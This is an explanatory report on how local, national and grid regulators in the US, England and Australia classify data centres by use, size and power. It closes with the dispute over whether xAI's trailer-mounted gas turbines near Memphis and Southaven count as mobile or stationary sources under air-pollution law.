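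The process moves the main decision earlier. Havering's Strategic Planning Committee approved the draft for consultation on 3 March, and residents could comment until 12 April. Havering Council's *Your questions about the East Havering Datacentre Campus* (2026) explains that the same committee decides whether to make the order. If it does, residents' best chance to oppose the campus in principle will have come before a developer proposes each building.

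Slough, west of London, has used a similar tool for about 30 years. In its simplified planning zone, developers can build data centres and warehouses without individual planning permission if they meet set conditions. Buro Happold credits the scheme with speeding up data centre development, but notes that it does not guarantee any investment in the electricity network. These tools suit places where a council already knows what it wants to allow, but they do not help a warehouse owner elsewhere in England who needs to know how a data centre is classed.

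### American tables of permitted uses

A typical American zoning code divides a city into districts and has a table showing which land uses each district allows and on what terms. A "P" in a cell usually means that an owner may build by right, without a public hearing or discretionary decision, if the project meets the written standards. Other entries mark a conditional use or special exception, which officials can approve, refuse or restrict after looking at the particular project. An empty cell normally means that the district does not allow the use.

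Some cities forbid any use that their land-use table does not list. Others let an official treat an unlisted use like the most similar listed one, so a data centre matched to a warehouse may be built wherever warehouses are allowed. Many codes combine the two and forbid unlisted uses unless an official finds a close enough match.

Aurora, a city west of Chicago, had no category for data centres, so for years its staff treated them as warehouses. They approved new ones by right and without public hearings, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Data Centers Spread, Cities Fight to Keep Up* (2026). CBS News' *Aurora, Illinois City Council to take up proposal for data center restrictions* quotes Alison Lindburg, the city's director of sustainability, as saying that data centres and warehouses have "very different operational requirements" for energy and parking. People living behind one site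 complained of a constant hum. Staff may not have approved that site themselves, since Fox Chicago's *Residents voice concerns ahead of end of Aurora data center pause* (2026) reports that the city council approved it in 2017.

The land-use table in St Petersburg, Florida, also leaves out data centres, but officials there reached the opposite result. The planning director, Derek Kilborn, explained the position to the mayor in a memorandum of 9 October 2026. City rules presume that an unlisted use is forbidden, and Kilborn found too little justification for treating data centres as similar to any permitted use, including utility infrastructure. WUSF's *Data centers prohibited under St. Petersburg's city code* reports that this rules out standalone data centres of any size, both by right and as special exceptions. A developer who wanted to build one would have to ask the city for a new rule,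 as Aurora's neighbours had to do to restrict them.

Even with the default, someone still has to judge similarity. In July 2026 a land-use lawyer, Bill Kloos, asked the city of Eugene, Oregon, to confirm that an unnamed client could use a former computer-chip factory as a data centre. The site has nearly 1.4 million square feet of buildings and lies in a zone for businesses with many employees. That zone allows information technology services, and Kloos argued that a data centre provides them through its computers, storage and networks. He also cited a section of the code that lets officials classify unlisted uses by their operating characteristics, building size, parking demand and traffic.

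Parking and traffic favour a data centre, but the planning director, Alissa Hunter, rejected the request on 8 September. She cited energy use, noise, water use and cooling, and the small number of jobs in a zone intended for large employers, according to KLCC's *Eugene says zoning doesn't allow data centers at former Hyundai/Hynix campus* (2026). The jobs argument is probably the stronger one, because the zone allows chip factories, which also use a great deal of power and water.

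Hunter's letter concerned one zone, but the city holds that no zone lists data centres as an allowed use and that they match no other allowed use (Moore, 2026, *Eugene bans city employees from signing non-disclosure agreements for data centers*). Many residents did not think this was enough. *Eugene residents call for moratorium on data centers* (KLCC, 2026) reported that more than 70 people signed up to speak at a council meeting on 14 September, and that some called for a 120-day halt to data centre development. Their worry is reasonable, because a ban that depends on one director's reading of the code is easier to reverse than one written into the code. The council will discuss the code on 14 December.

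Officials in Tallahassee, Florida, disagreed about whether their land-use code allowed data centres. The city manager, Reese Goad, said that data centres "cannot exist in Tallahassee today". Commissioner Jeremy Matlow replied that the code did not define them at all, and that other places allow them in industrial zones, which Tallahassee also has. The commission accepted Goad's reading and rejected a pause by three votes to two, according to WTXL's *Leon County moves to pause large-scale data centers*. A developer could still test Matlow's reading by applying to build in an industrial zone.

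A third approach, between approval and a ban, is to review each project individually. In Hillsborough County, around Tampa, the standard districts do not list data centres as permitted, so a developer would need specific approval through planned-development zoning, according to Williams in *Tampa moves toward possible data center moratorium*. County staff have suggested keeping that requirement or making data centres a conditional use in certain districts. Either option gives officials control over each project but makes decisions slower and less predictable.

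### Buying time with a moratorium

A city that does not trust its existing categories can impose a moratorium on applications or approvals while it writes a new one. In many American states, developers can be judged under the old rules if they apply before the city changes them, so public debate about tougher rules may set off a rush of applications. A moratorium prevents that rush, but for a fixed period it also blocks projects that would have caused little trouble.

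Zephyrhills, Florida, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centres in June 2026, although nobody had proposed one there. The city clerk, Ricardo Quinones, said that the city did not know what effect a data centre would have and would use the year to study it, according to WUSF's *Zephyrhills City Council puts a one-year moratorium on data centers* (2026). In Pinellas Park, a company had already proposed a 17,500-square-foot data centre, and in June officials were still working out how to classify it. The city adopted its own one-year moratorium in August.

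In autumn 2025, Aurora, Illinois, stopped new data centre projects for 180 days. Lindburg said the city did not even have a definition of a data centre, and that staff used the time to study best practice, consult other municipalities and hear from residents. In March 2026 the council adopted a formal definition and required its approval for every new data centre, as WNIJ's *Aurora passes some of the strongest data center regulations in Illinois* (2026) reported. The council also extended the pause by 30 days.

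A separate class for data centres let Aurora set requirements that would have made no sense for a warehouse. Developers must study noise and water use before they build, and generators and chillers must be at least 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) from homes. Once a site opens, its operator must report its energy use, water use and noise. Some other governments have tied their new classes to size, but Aurora's council votes on new data centres of any size.

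Aurora's new standards do not cover the data centres already open or the five in development, so they came too late for the residents who had complained most. CBS News' *Aurora City Council approves proposed restrictions for new data centers* reports that the city still expects those sites to disclose their energy, water and noise figures. The rules also apply only within the city. A week before Aurora's vote, the council in Joliet, also in the Chicago suburbs, approved the largest data centre in Illinois.

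## How do regulators sort data centres by size, and where do they draw the line?

Many governments that treat data centres as a separate category divide them by size, though Aurora's council votes on every new one. A size threshold can decide whether neighbours get a public hearing, whether a national minister may take the decision instead of the local council, or what a developer must do before connecting to the grid. Adopted and proposed thresholds for a single site range from 15 MW to 100 MW. Some apply to the computing equipment, some to the grid connection and some to a whole campus, so the same number may cover quite different facilities in different places.

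### Hearings and bans in local zoning

Norfolk, Virginia, has two small co-location sites and no large data centre, and its zoning code does not treat data centres as a distinct use. Its Planning Commission has unanimously recommended two new categories, according to WVTF's *Norfolk considers requiring council approval for large data centers*. A developer could build a data centre under 30,000 square feet (about 2,800 square metres), or one using less than 25 MW, by right in office, business, industrial and institutional areas. Larger data centres would be limited to industrial districts and certain business parks, and would need a conditional use permit, which involves a public hearing and lets the council attach conditions. Developers in both categories would have to submit plans showing noise and energy impacts. The council expected to take up the proposal in December 2026.

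The word "or" in that description could change which data centres need a hearing. If a data centre counts as small when it passes either the floor-area test or the power test, a 29,000-square-foot hall drawing 60 MW avoids a hearing because of its floor area, and a 200,000-square-foot building drawing 20 MW avoids one because of its power use. If it has to pass both tests, the two buildings go to the council.

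Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, has proposed a Data Center Accountability Framework that would end by-right approval for data centres above 25 MW throughout the state. It would change little in Norfolk if the council adopts its own rule, but any county that approves large sites without a hearing could no longer do so.

LEX 18's *Lexington planners recommend approval of new data center zoning rules* (2026) reported that planning staff in Lexington, Kentucky, recommended approval of new data centre rules in July 2026. The proposed rules separate server rooms from "minor" and "major" data centres. A class for server rooms settles whether the computers in an office are merely incidental to it, a question that English planners handle case by case.

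Oro Valley, a town near Tucson in Arizona, has gone furthest. Its current code allows data centres of any size in commercial and technology park zones and sets no limits on their noise, energy or water use. Staff told the Planning and Zoning Commission that the town would legally have to approve any application that met the code. On 27 October 2026 the commission voted 4–1 to recommend banning data centres that need 20 MW or more, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Oro Valley panel backs ban on 'hyperscale' data centers, adds tougher reporting* (2026). Smaller ones would need a conditional use permit, and server rooms that support an existing business would stay legal. Developers could still ask the council to rezone land for a larger facility, which requires neighbourhood meetings and two commission hearings. The commission also wants to review the code every two years instead of every five.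 The Town Council has not yet voted.

A staff member said the 20 MW cutoff was "purely by judgment" and that there was "no magic to that number". The cutoff matches the city of Tucson's definition, which Pima County is also considering. One commissioner preferred 10 MW, another questioned whether the town should permit any standalone data centre, and the chair thought a total ban would drive away companies that need more capacity than a server closet provides. Copying a neighbour's cutoff means a developer cannot gain by moving a few miles down the road, but the number may still not suit the town that copies it.

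The staff estimate that 20 MW is about the power used by 20,000 homes, and Oro Valley has about 24,000. A data centre just under the 20 MW limit would therefore use nearly as much electricity as all the homes in town, though it would be a much smaller addition in a big city. Florida defines a large facility as one of 50 MW or more, two and a half times Oro Valley's figure.

The commissioners also worried about water use, but the megawatt limit is a poor guide to it. Because operators do not disclose their water use, staff assumed 72,000 gallons a day for each megawatt. A 20 MW site would then use 1.44 million gallons a day, about a third of what the whole town uses on a winter day. That estimate is almost certainly too high. It implies more than 11 litres for every kilowatt-hour, while carrying away a kilowatt-hour of heat by evaporation takes about 1.5 litres. Cooling towers also flush some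 water away, but seldom more than they evaporate. Counting evaporation alone, a 20 MW site would need about 190,000 gallons a day. The proposal would bar the use of drinking water for cooling unless the council agrees. Staff also suggested a separate ordinance for all large water users, including chip and battery factories, which would apply according to water use and so would not need to define a data centre.

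### Opting in to national consent in England

In England, developers of the largest infrastructure apply to the national government instead of the local council. The Planning Act 2008 lists the types of project that count as nationally significant. For each application, a minister grants or refuses a development consent order, which can combine planning permission with powers to buy land compulsorily. Power stations above a threshold must use the national route. The 2008 list leaves out data centres, which one peer described as "a dream on the horizon" when Parliament drew it up.

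Ministers chose to let data centre developers opt in to the national system. Section 35 of the Act allows the Secretary of State to direct a project into that system if it is nationally significant, and 2013 regulations list the kinds of business project that qualify. The housing ministry laid an amendment adding data centres to that list in October 2025. Harrower and Glasgow (2026), in *Data centres now Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects*, date the final regulations to 8 January 2026.

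The regulations set no size threshold. According to WilmerHale, the Secretary of State decides case by case, based on factors including a data centre's physical size and its likely effect on the local economy. CMS saw significant uncertainty because the only indication of what counted as nationally significant was a general 2013 policy statement on business projects.

Developers used the old statement anyway. The *Request Document SDC M40 Campus Section 35 Direction* describes a campus of about 300 MW and up to 240,000 square metres, with a building footprint six times an indicative threshold from 2013. If the 240,000 square metres refers to the footprint, that threshold was roughly 40,000 square metres. The applicant also argued that the campus's power and floorspace would place it among the ten largest data centres built or approved in the country, and cited a £2 billion investment and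 about 400 jobs. Without a fixed threshold, applicants can choose the comparisons that make their projects look biggest.

By July 2026 ministers had directed three data centres into the national system, at Wapseys Wood in Buckinghamshire, Ampthill Road in Bedford and New Barn Lane in Dartford. Nancy Stuart (2026), of the planning consultancy Lichfields, did not take this as a sign of great enthusiasm, because two of the three include on-site power generation that would need national consent anyway, which made a single application the only sensible choice. Ministers accepted the third on its own merits, citing its economic impact, contribution to growth, large physical size and cross-boundary effects. On 2 December 2026 they also directed a campus near King's Lynn into the national system (*Data Centre Campus, Longmarsh Green Energy, Norfolk*, 2026).

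The national route has fixed timetables, and the government wants to cut the typical time to consent from about 18 months to 12. The route also requires a mature design and a lot of detailed work before the developer applies. Stuart expects it to appeal more to developers who face an unsupportive council. If so, the projects that leave the local system will tend to be the ones local people most want to decide. Peers raised this concern about local democracy and accountability in the House of Lords, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations Debate* (2025). They also objected that ministers had not published a draft policy statement alongside the regulations, so Parliament was approving the route before anyone knew which projects would qualify for it.

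Ministers promised a National Policy Statement for data centres in October 2025. They said it would set out the "parameters, thresholds and other relevant factors" that may indicate national significance, according to UK Parliament's *National Infrastructure Planning* (2025). The government published the draft on 28 October 2026. Its threshold is a rated IT load of 100 MW or more, according to EconoTimes' *Commons Panel Examines Planning Rules for Large UK Data Centers* (2026).

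Developers of projects above that line must still ask to enter the national process, although EconoTimes's description suggests that entry is automatic. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026), the statement will apply to projects "requesting direction into" the regime. The 100 MW figure is indicative, so meeting it strengthens a developer's request but doesn't force the project into the national system. Ministers can also accept a smaller project or turn down a larger one. Under a separate power, they can direct a project out of the national system where another consenting route would suit it better.

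A 100 MW data centre would have about a twentieth of the UK's present capacity of roughly 2,000 MW, so the 100 MW threshold is a plausible measure of national importance today. It may not be for long, because the government expects the country to need around 6,000 MW by 2030, when the same site would make up less than 2 per cent of the total.

As well as a different decision-maker, a qualifying project would get a "presumption of consent" under the draft, meaning ministers would be unlikely to refuse a data centre because of its remaining harms "in all but exceptional circumstances". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) points out that councils may also have to take the statement into account when they decide ordinary planning applications. A policy written for sites above 100 MW could then also help a 40 MW site that stays in the local planning system.

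The draft is not yet policy. The government's consultation closes on 8 January 2027, and a committee of MPs is also examining the text. In its call for evidence, UK Parliament's *National Policy Statement for Data Centres Committee launches call for evidence* (2026), the committee asks whether the 100 MW threshold is appropriate and captures the projects most likely to have national effects. It also asks whether the draft can cope with future changes in technology and with the combined demands of several data centres on the same energy infrastructure. Responses are due by 21 December.

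A threshold applied to each project separately does not account for combined demand. Four 90 MW data centres on the same stretch of grid would need more power than one 300 MW campus, yet none of them would reach the indicative threshold.

The consenting class settles little on its own, as a real 90 MW scheme at Iver in Buckinghamshire also shows. The council refused permission, but the Secretary of State granted it on the developer's appeal. Environmental groups went to court because nobody had carried out an environmental impact assessment. The government conceded that it had made a "serious logical error" in deciding that none was needed, because it had relied on green commitments that the developer was not bound to keep. It agreed that the court should quash the permission. Officials would have faced the same question about an assessment if the site had been 110 MW and taken the national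 route.

### Large loads on the grid

Grid companies care about size because they have to build for the most power a customer might draw, and a request for 300 MW can require new lines and a substation. If the data centre never opens, or opens at half the planned size, other customers may pay for equipment that nobody needs. Regulators therefore put the biggest customers, called large loads, in a separate class.

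In October 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates electricity transmission between states, to write standard rules for connecting electricity users with loads above 20 MW. Under his proposal, these users would pay for all the network upgrades they needed, and those that agreed to cut their use on request would get faster treatment.

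FERC settled on a 50 MW threshold in its orders of June 2026. A customer falls in the class if it takes that much at one site, connects at more than 69 kilovolts and is not co-located with a generator. The commission also allowed regional alternatives, so the threshold may vary across the country. The 50 MW threshold excludes a 30 MW data centre that Wright's proposal would have covered, along with many mid-sized factories and hospitals.

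FERC's voltage condition keeps federal rules away from the lower-voltage local lines that state regulators oversee. It probably excludes few big data centres, because halving the voltage doubles the current that the lines must carry, so a 50 MW customer has good reason to connect at high voltage. The generator condition leaves a bigger gap, because it excludes a data centre that draws the same power from a plant next door, even though that data centre may still need the grid when the plant stops.

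Texas, whose grid is mostly outside FERC's jurisdiction, had already set a threshold of 75 MW in a 2025 law. A customer requesting that much power at one site must pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and disclose whether it is pursuing a similar request elsewhere in the state, which helps planners avoid counting the same project twice. Large loads that connect after 2025 must accept power cuts in an emergency before households lose power. The state's utility regulator may lower the threshold if it finds this necessary.

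Australian governments have proposed lower thresholds with heavier duties. Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026) describes a federal plan with three tiers. Facilities below 30 MW would be exempt, those from 30 to 100 MW would face baseline duties that the government has not yet set, and those above 100 MW would have to bring forward enough new renewable generation to offset all their electricity use. New South Wales has proposed rules that start at 15 MW. According to Mondaq's *NSW Data Centre Guidelines And Network Connection Consultation Paper*, developers above that size would post a bond of A$30,000 per megawatt to deter speculative applications, pay a network upgrade fee of up to A$200,000 per megawatt, and agree to cut their demand by a quarter for up to two hours when the grid is under stress.

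A threshold can also serve only to trigger a notification. Victoria's government approved plans to make power distributors alert the energy minister before connecting any project over 30 MW, after officials warned that the state lacked oversight of how data centres would affect the grid, according to The Straits Times' *Australian energy officials warned of data centre risk*. The Indian Express' *Why NITI Aayog wants stricter power, water checks before approving data centres* describes a framework from an Indian government think tank that would require sites above 20 MW to be able to reduce their demand automatically, though states would not have to adopt it.

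| Place | What officials would measure | Threshold | What changes above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norfolk, Virginia | Floor area or power use | 30,000 sq ft or 25 MW | Public hearing and conditional permit | Before the council |
| Virginia | Power use | 25 MW | No by-right approval | Governor's proposal |
| Oro Valley, Arizona | Power across a campus | 20 MW | Ban, unless the council rezones | Before the council |
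| England | Rated IT load | 100 MW, indicative | Stronger case for opting in to national consent | Draft, open for comment |
| United States | Load at one site, above 69 kilovolts | 50 MW | Federal rules for connecting large loads | Orders issued June 2026 |
| Texas | Load at one site | 75 MW | Study fee, disclosure and emergency cuts | Law passed in 2025 |
| Australia | Final connection capacity | 30 MW and 100 MW | Baseline duties, then substantial ones | Proposal |
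| New South Wales | Rated connection capacity | 15 MW | Bond, upgrade fee and demand cuts | Proposal |

The grid thresholds vary by a factor of five without an obvious engineering reason. Some variation makes sense, because a 20 MW customer affects a small network more than a large one. The duties also differ, and a rule that only requires a developer to file a few forms can start low. A rule that requires new wind farms will apply to firms that cannot afford them if it starts at 15 MW.

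### What each measure captures

Floor area is the easiest measure to check, since it appears on the plans and an inspector can confirm it with a tape measure. Planners can use it to judge how bulky a building will look. How much electricity a building of a given floor area needs depends on how much equipment operators pack into each square foot, and that has changed enormously.

A floor-area limit set when racks drew 10 kilowatts each allows about ten times the electrical load if the building is filled with AI racks that draw 100 kilowatts each. Norfolk's proposed limit, for example, is 30,000 square feet. If racks fill half of a building that size and each needs 30 square feet, including its share of the aisles, the building holds 500 racks. Those racks would draw 5 MW in an ordinary data centre and 50 MW in an AI data centre, though the real figures depend on the layout.

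Site area is also of little use to a town worried about its power supply, because a small site can hold a data centre that draws a lot of power. Oro Valley's staff pointed to a campus in the Ahwatukee area of Phoenix whose developer says it can supply more than 250 MW on 38 acres (about 15 hectares). At that density, a 20 MW facility would fit on about three acres. Amazon's campus at Didcot covers one and a half times as much land as the Phoenix one. Site area is still a sensible threshold for rules that protect farmland or open country, and English rules on environmental assessment use it to pick out industrial and urban projects for closer examination.

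Rated IT load comes closer to what distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse, and a regulator interested in how much AI computing a country has would probably choose it. But it leaves out overheads, which vary from site to site. A site with 99 MW of IT load and 50 per cent overheads, the top of Epoch AI's range, would draw about 149 MW at full load. One with 100 MW and 20 per cent overheads, the bottom of the range, would draw 120 MW. Under the English draft, only the second site reaches the indicative threshold, although it would draw less power from the grid.

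The operator also supplies the figure for rated IT load, which an inspector cannot see from the street. The load can rise during a building's life if a tenant replaces old servers with AI racks. The power supply and cooling limit such upgrades, so a regulator who wants to catch them might do better to record those limits when the building opens. Annual energy reports of the kind Oro Valley proposes would show the change afterwards.

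Peak demand, or the connection capacity that the operator has contracted for, is the natural trigger for grid rules because it is what the grid has to supply. The utility writes the number into a contract, meters it and can limit it. Using this measure also rewards efficient cooling, since every megawatt saved lowers the figure. But it counts only power drawn from the grid. An operator that installs gas turbines or large batteries can lower its peak demand while its computers use as much power as before. Neighbours may then be worse off if the power comes from turbines near their homes. A data centre that generated all its own electricity would have a peak demand of zero, so grid rules based on this measure would not cover it.

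The industry is outgrowing all the megawatt measures. If the capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every ten months, as Epoch AI estimates, it would have been around 150 MW in mid-2024, when a 100 MW threshold would have picked out only the very biggest facilities. That threshold is now a tenth of the largest site's capacity. Grid rules can keep it, because a 100 MW facility strains a substation as much as it ever did. But a rule meant to single out exceptional projects will catch more ordinary ones every year.

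### Adding up phases and neighbours

Most large data centres are built in stages. A developer may open one hall, sign a tenant and then build the next, so the size of the project depends on when it is measured. Suppose a company builds a 12 MW data centre in Oro Valley and applies two years later to build another 12 MW next door. Each is under the 20 MW limit, but together they total 24 MW.

Oro Valley's draft partly addresses this by counting power across interconnected parcels or buildings that form a campus. The only member of the public to speak at the commission's hearing, a programme manager with the Coalition for Sonoran Desert Protection, asked the town to also count phased expansions and related parcels together. Without that change, the answer for the second 12 MW might depend on whether a cable joins the two buildings.

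Australia's federal plan measures a data centre by its "ultimate" connection capacity, so its final size counts from the start. This works well when the developer has already asked the grid company for the full amount, as many do to reserve it, but less well when the developer has no firm plans for later phases or chooses not to disclose them.

The same plan has a second test that adds up separate sites. A company with a cumulative portfolio of 150 MW or more, such as five 30 MW sites, would face the strictest duties even if no single site exceeds 100 MW. Splitting a project between towns would therefore not avoid those duties, but a developer could put each site in a different company, which would shift the argument to ownership. The test could also treat a firm with many modest sites more harshly than a rival with one 95 MW site. The drafters would have to decide whether sites below 30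 MW count towards the total, since six 25 MW sites would also add up to 150 MW.

FERC and Texas count load at a single site, which leaves room for argument about where a site ends. Pollution officials faced that question at Didcot and counted all of Amazon's generators as one plant. English courts have faced the same question in environmental assessment, where lawyers call splitting a project to avoid scrutiny "salami-slicing".

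Counting everything together can also be harsh. An operator with 19 MW would cross Oro Valley's limit by adding just 2 MW. If the rule applied to the whole campus, previously lawful buildings might no longer comply. If it applied only to the addition, the town would be refusing 2 MW of new load while leaving 19 MW in place. Drafters can soften this by letting existing buildings keep their status and counting only capacity added after a fixed date, but that gives developers who built early an advantage over later ones.

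Under England's opt-in, a developer gains by reaching 100 MW, because that strengthens the case for the national route and a presumption of consent. It therefore has a reason to present several phases as one project, or to include an option for a later hall that it may never build. The rules for adding up phases have to guard against exaggeration in England and understatement in Oro Valley.

### Do developers stay just below the line?

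Researchers can detect bunching by comparing the number of projects just below the line with the number just above it. If developers ignored the line, the counts would change smoothly across it. Many projects at 49 MW and hardly any at 51 MW suggest that developers are responding to the rule.

Solar farms in England above 50 MW used to need national consent, which cost more and took longer than applying to a council. When the government consulted on changing the threshold in 2024, it said that many developers were capping their projects just below 50 MW. Panels had also become more efficient since Parliament set the figure in 2008, so a field that once held a medium-sized solar farm could now hold one over the limit. This made the threshold stricter without any change in the law, much as denser chips make a floor-area limit for data centres looser. Ministers raised the solar threshold to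 100 MW from the end of 2025.

Those solar farms were probably smaller than they would otherwise have been, so the country got less clean power from sites that councils had already approved. The choice of measure also mattered, because planners count a solar farm's capacity at the inverters, which convert its output for the grid. A developer could therefore install extra panels without going over 50 MW.

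The closest evidence on data centres comes from California. The state's energy commission licenses fuel-burning power plants of 50 MW or more, and it treats a data centre's backup generators as such a plant. It can exempt plants of up to 100 MW if they will not cause substantial harm, leaving approval to local authorities. Several data centres in Santa Clara and San Jose applied for the exemption with 96 to 99 MW of backup capacity. It seems unlikely that so many happened to need just under the 100 MW limit.

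California's commission also makes the limit easier to meet by counting a plant's capacity as the most power the data centre could use, because the generators serve nothing else. A site can therefore install generators with a combined rating well above 100 MW, to cover breakdowns, and still qualify. If officials had added up the ratings of all the generators, as the Environment Agency did at Didcot, some of those projects would have been too big for the exemption.

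These cases are suggestive, but they are not a measurement. No published study appears to compare the number of data centres on either side of a size threshold with the number expected without the rule. Most of the thresholds in the table are too new for such a study or are still proposals. Public records of data centre sizes also mix IT load, grid capacity and generator capacity, so combining them could create a false cluster or hide a real one. Texas may offer the best chance of a proper test, because its 75 MW threshold has been law since 2025 and grid planners there receive requests of every size.

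Developers are more likely to size projects just below a threshold when costs jump sharply there. If the fee proposed in New South Wales applied to a site's full capacity, a developer planning 16 MW in Sydney would owe A$3.2 million, but could avoid the fee by building 14.9 MW. A developer planning 60 MW would owe A$12 million, but would have little reason to shrink the project because avoiding the fee would mean giving up three quarters of it. The state could remove most of the incentive to downsize by charging only for capacity above 15 MW, so that the 16 MW site would owe A$200,000.

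A ban cannot be graduated in the same way. In Oro Valley, a developer could get a permit for a 19.9 MW data centre but would need a rezoning for a 20 MW one, so if any data centres come, they will probably cluster just under the limit. The town may not mind, because its staff want to keep out facilities that would dominate the local power supply, and a developer who shrinks a 40 MW plan to 19.9 MW has done roughly what they hoped. They would have more reason to worry if the developer built the other 20.1 MW just outside the town, on the same power lines.

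## Do gas turbines on trailers count as a power plant?

A data centre that generates its own electricity may escape the rules for large grid customers, but burning gas brings it under air-pollution law. In the United States, the permits it needs depend on whether its engines count as stationary or mobile. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has run dozens of gas turbines on trailers near Memphis, Tennessee, without air permits, because officials accepted that the turbines were mobile. A federal judge rejected that classification in October 2026, fifteen months after the first turbines reached the site in dispute. SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, and it is now called SpaceXAI.

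### Stationary and mobile sources

Under the Clean Air Act, the main US air-pollution law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national air-quality standards and each state writes a plan for meeting them. Once the EPA approves a state's plan, federal courts can enforce it.

A stationary source is a building, structure, facility or installation that emits pollution, such as a power station. In Mississippi, a stationary source needs one permit for construction and another for operation, unless a listed exemption applies. A source that could emit 250 US tons (about 227 metric tons) or more of a pollutant in a year counts as "major" and needs a stricter permit. For that permit, the applicant has to model the effect on local air, the public can comment, and the emission limits must reflect the best available pollution controls.

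Mobile sources include cars, lorries, aircraft and construction machinery. Their owners don't need a permit to construct, because regulators instead require manufacturers to certify the engines to emission standards. Nonroad engines are mobile sources that are not road vehicles, including portable equipment such as a small generator on a trailer. Certifying the engine suits a generator that moves between building sites, since getting a separate permit for each site would be impractical.

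Federal rules exclude an engine from the nonroad class if it is portable but stays at one location for more than 12 consecutive months, or if the federal performance standards for new stationary sources already apply to it. Those standards cover stationary turbines with a heat input of about 3 MW or more, and they define a stationary turbine as one that is "not self-propelled or intended to be propelled while performing its function". The definition expressly allows for a turbine "mounted on a vehicle for portability". This wording is central to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI. The American civil rights organisation reads it to mean that a turbine on a trailer is stationary if it generates electricity while parked.

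### From Memphis to Southaven

xAI first used the turbines at Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. The NAACP alleges that 16 turbines with a capacity of about 105 MW were powering it by August 2024, and that the number had reached 35, with about 421 MW, by the end of March 2025. Local officials held that the turbines needed no permit because they were nonroad engines, an argument that the NAACP calls a "so-called 'nonroad engine loophole'". xAI later removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The permit caps the site's emissions of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, at 87 tons a year.

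For its second data centre, Colossus 2, xAI put the power plant about a mile away in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi, which brought in a different regulator. Brent Mayo, xAI's vice president of operations, emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality on 25 July 2025. The department replied four days later in Whitlock's *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines* (2025). Jaricus Whitlock, who runs the air division, understood that the turbines would be "mobile", because each would stay on a flatbed trailer, and "temporary", because xAI intended each to stay for less than twelve months. They were therefore exempt for as long as both conditions held. Whitlock also "implores" xAI to keep its emissions down, though the department had given up the power to set limits.

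The first three turbines arrived on 1 August, and xAI kept adding more. When the total reached 46, the department told reporters that the company did not have to give notice of new ones. Asked whether there was any limit, officials said they were "evaluating the situation".

| Date | Turbines at Southaven | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 3 | Three days after the state's letter |
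| 31 October 2025 | 18 | Exempt, in the state's view |
| 15 January 2026 | At least 27 | EPA publishes a new turbine rule |
| May 2026 | 46 | The month after the NAACP sued |
| 30 July 2026 | 69 | State sets dates for retiring them all |

The state applied the twelve-month limit to each turbine separately. A company could therefore run a power plant for years, as long as it replaced each trailer before it reached the limit. Under the state's schedule, the last temporary turbine will stop by 14 July 2027, almost two years after the first arrived.

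Two days before the first twelve-month limit on individual turbines expired, the department agreed that 13 turbines could stay longer, three of them by as much as five months. Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* reported that xAI had asked for more time because supply problems were delaying 41 permanent turbines. Under Whitlock's letter, those 13 would no longer have counted as temporary, so they would have lost the exemption.

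The permanent turbines show how much the classification matters. Mississippi treated them as a stationary source and issued a permit in March 2026 for a 1,200 MW plant that may emit about 423 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 0.35 tons per megawatt. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 trailer turbines, which were exempt and total 495 MW, could emit about 1,700 tons a year. That is 3.4 tons per megawatt, almost ten times the permitted plant's rate. Actual emissions may be lower because the trailer turbines did not all run all the time. Thermal images from 31 October 2025 showed at least nine of the 18 then on site in operation. But even a sixth of the estimate would exceed the 250-ton threshold for a major source.

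### The federal rule of January 2026

The EPA's *New Source Performance Standards Review for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, created a subcategory for "stationary combustion turbines that are used in temporary applications". A turbine can therefore be both temporary and stationary under the federal standards, so Mississippi's reason for exempting xAI's turbines does not hold under them. The EPA also wrote that it had historically regulated turbines, "even those that may be portable", as stationary sources, not nonroad engines. Campaigners in Memphis took this as confirmation of what they had argued for months.

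The subcategory covers turbines with a heat input of up to 850 million British thermal units an hour, about 250 MW, that operate for less than 24 months, according to *EPA's New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), a client note from the law firm Clark Hill. This would include every model the NAACP lists at Southaven. An operator cannot restart the 24 months by swapping one temporary turbine for another. These turbines get a looser limit on nitrogen oxides, but that limit does not determine whether a large group of them needs a construction permit.

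The rule also contains a conditional exclusion. A portable turbine would not count as stationary if it met the definition of a nonroad engine and its manufacturer had certified it to emission standards for mobile sources. The law firm Clark Hill points out that the current nonroad definition does not mention turbines, and that the exclusion cannot take effect until the EPA writes nonroad standards for them, which would require a separate rule. The EPA indicated that turbines might qualify as a kind of internal combustion engine, which would make such a rule possible.

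The campaigners and the law firms are both right because they describe the rules at different dates. Portable turbines were stationary under the federal standards in January 2026, but the EPA had described how it might later reclassify them as mobile. Developers have a strong interest in that change. Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”* (2026), another law firm's note, explains that it could let them avoid the permits and pollution controls required of major stationary sources.

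The EPA does not appear to have proposed it yet. In May 2026 the agency proposed a different change, which Frantz Ward expected would let developers build foundations and some structures before getting a permit. It then corrected technical and typographical errors in the January rule (EPA 2026). The EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, a web page last updated on 1 October, lists the construction proposal as the only upcoming action. It still lists turbines under stationary sources and portable engines under a separate heading.

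### The lawsuit and the October rulings

The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue a polluter when the government does not. The NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026. They claim the companies built and ran a stationary source without state permits, failed to install the controls required for a major source, and broke federal rules on hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde. They want the court to shut the turbines down until xAI has permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

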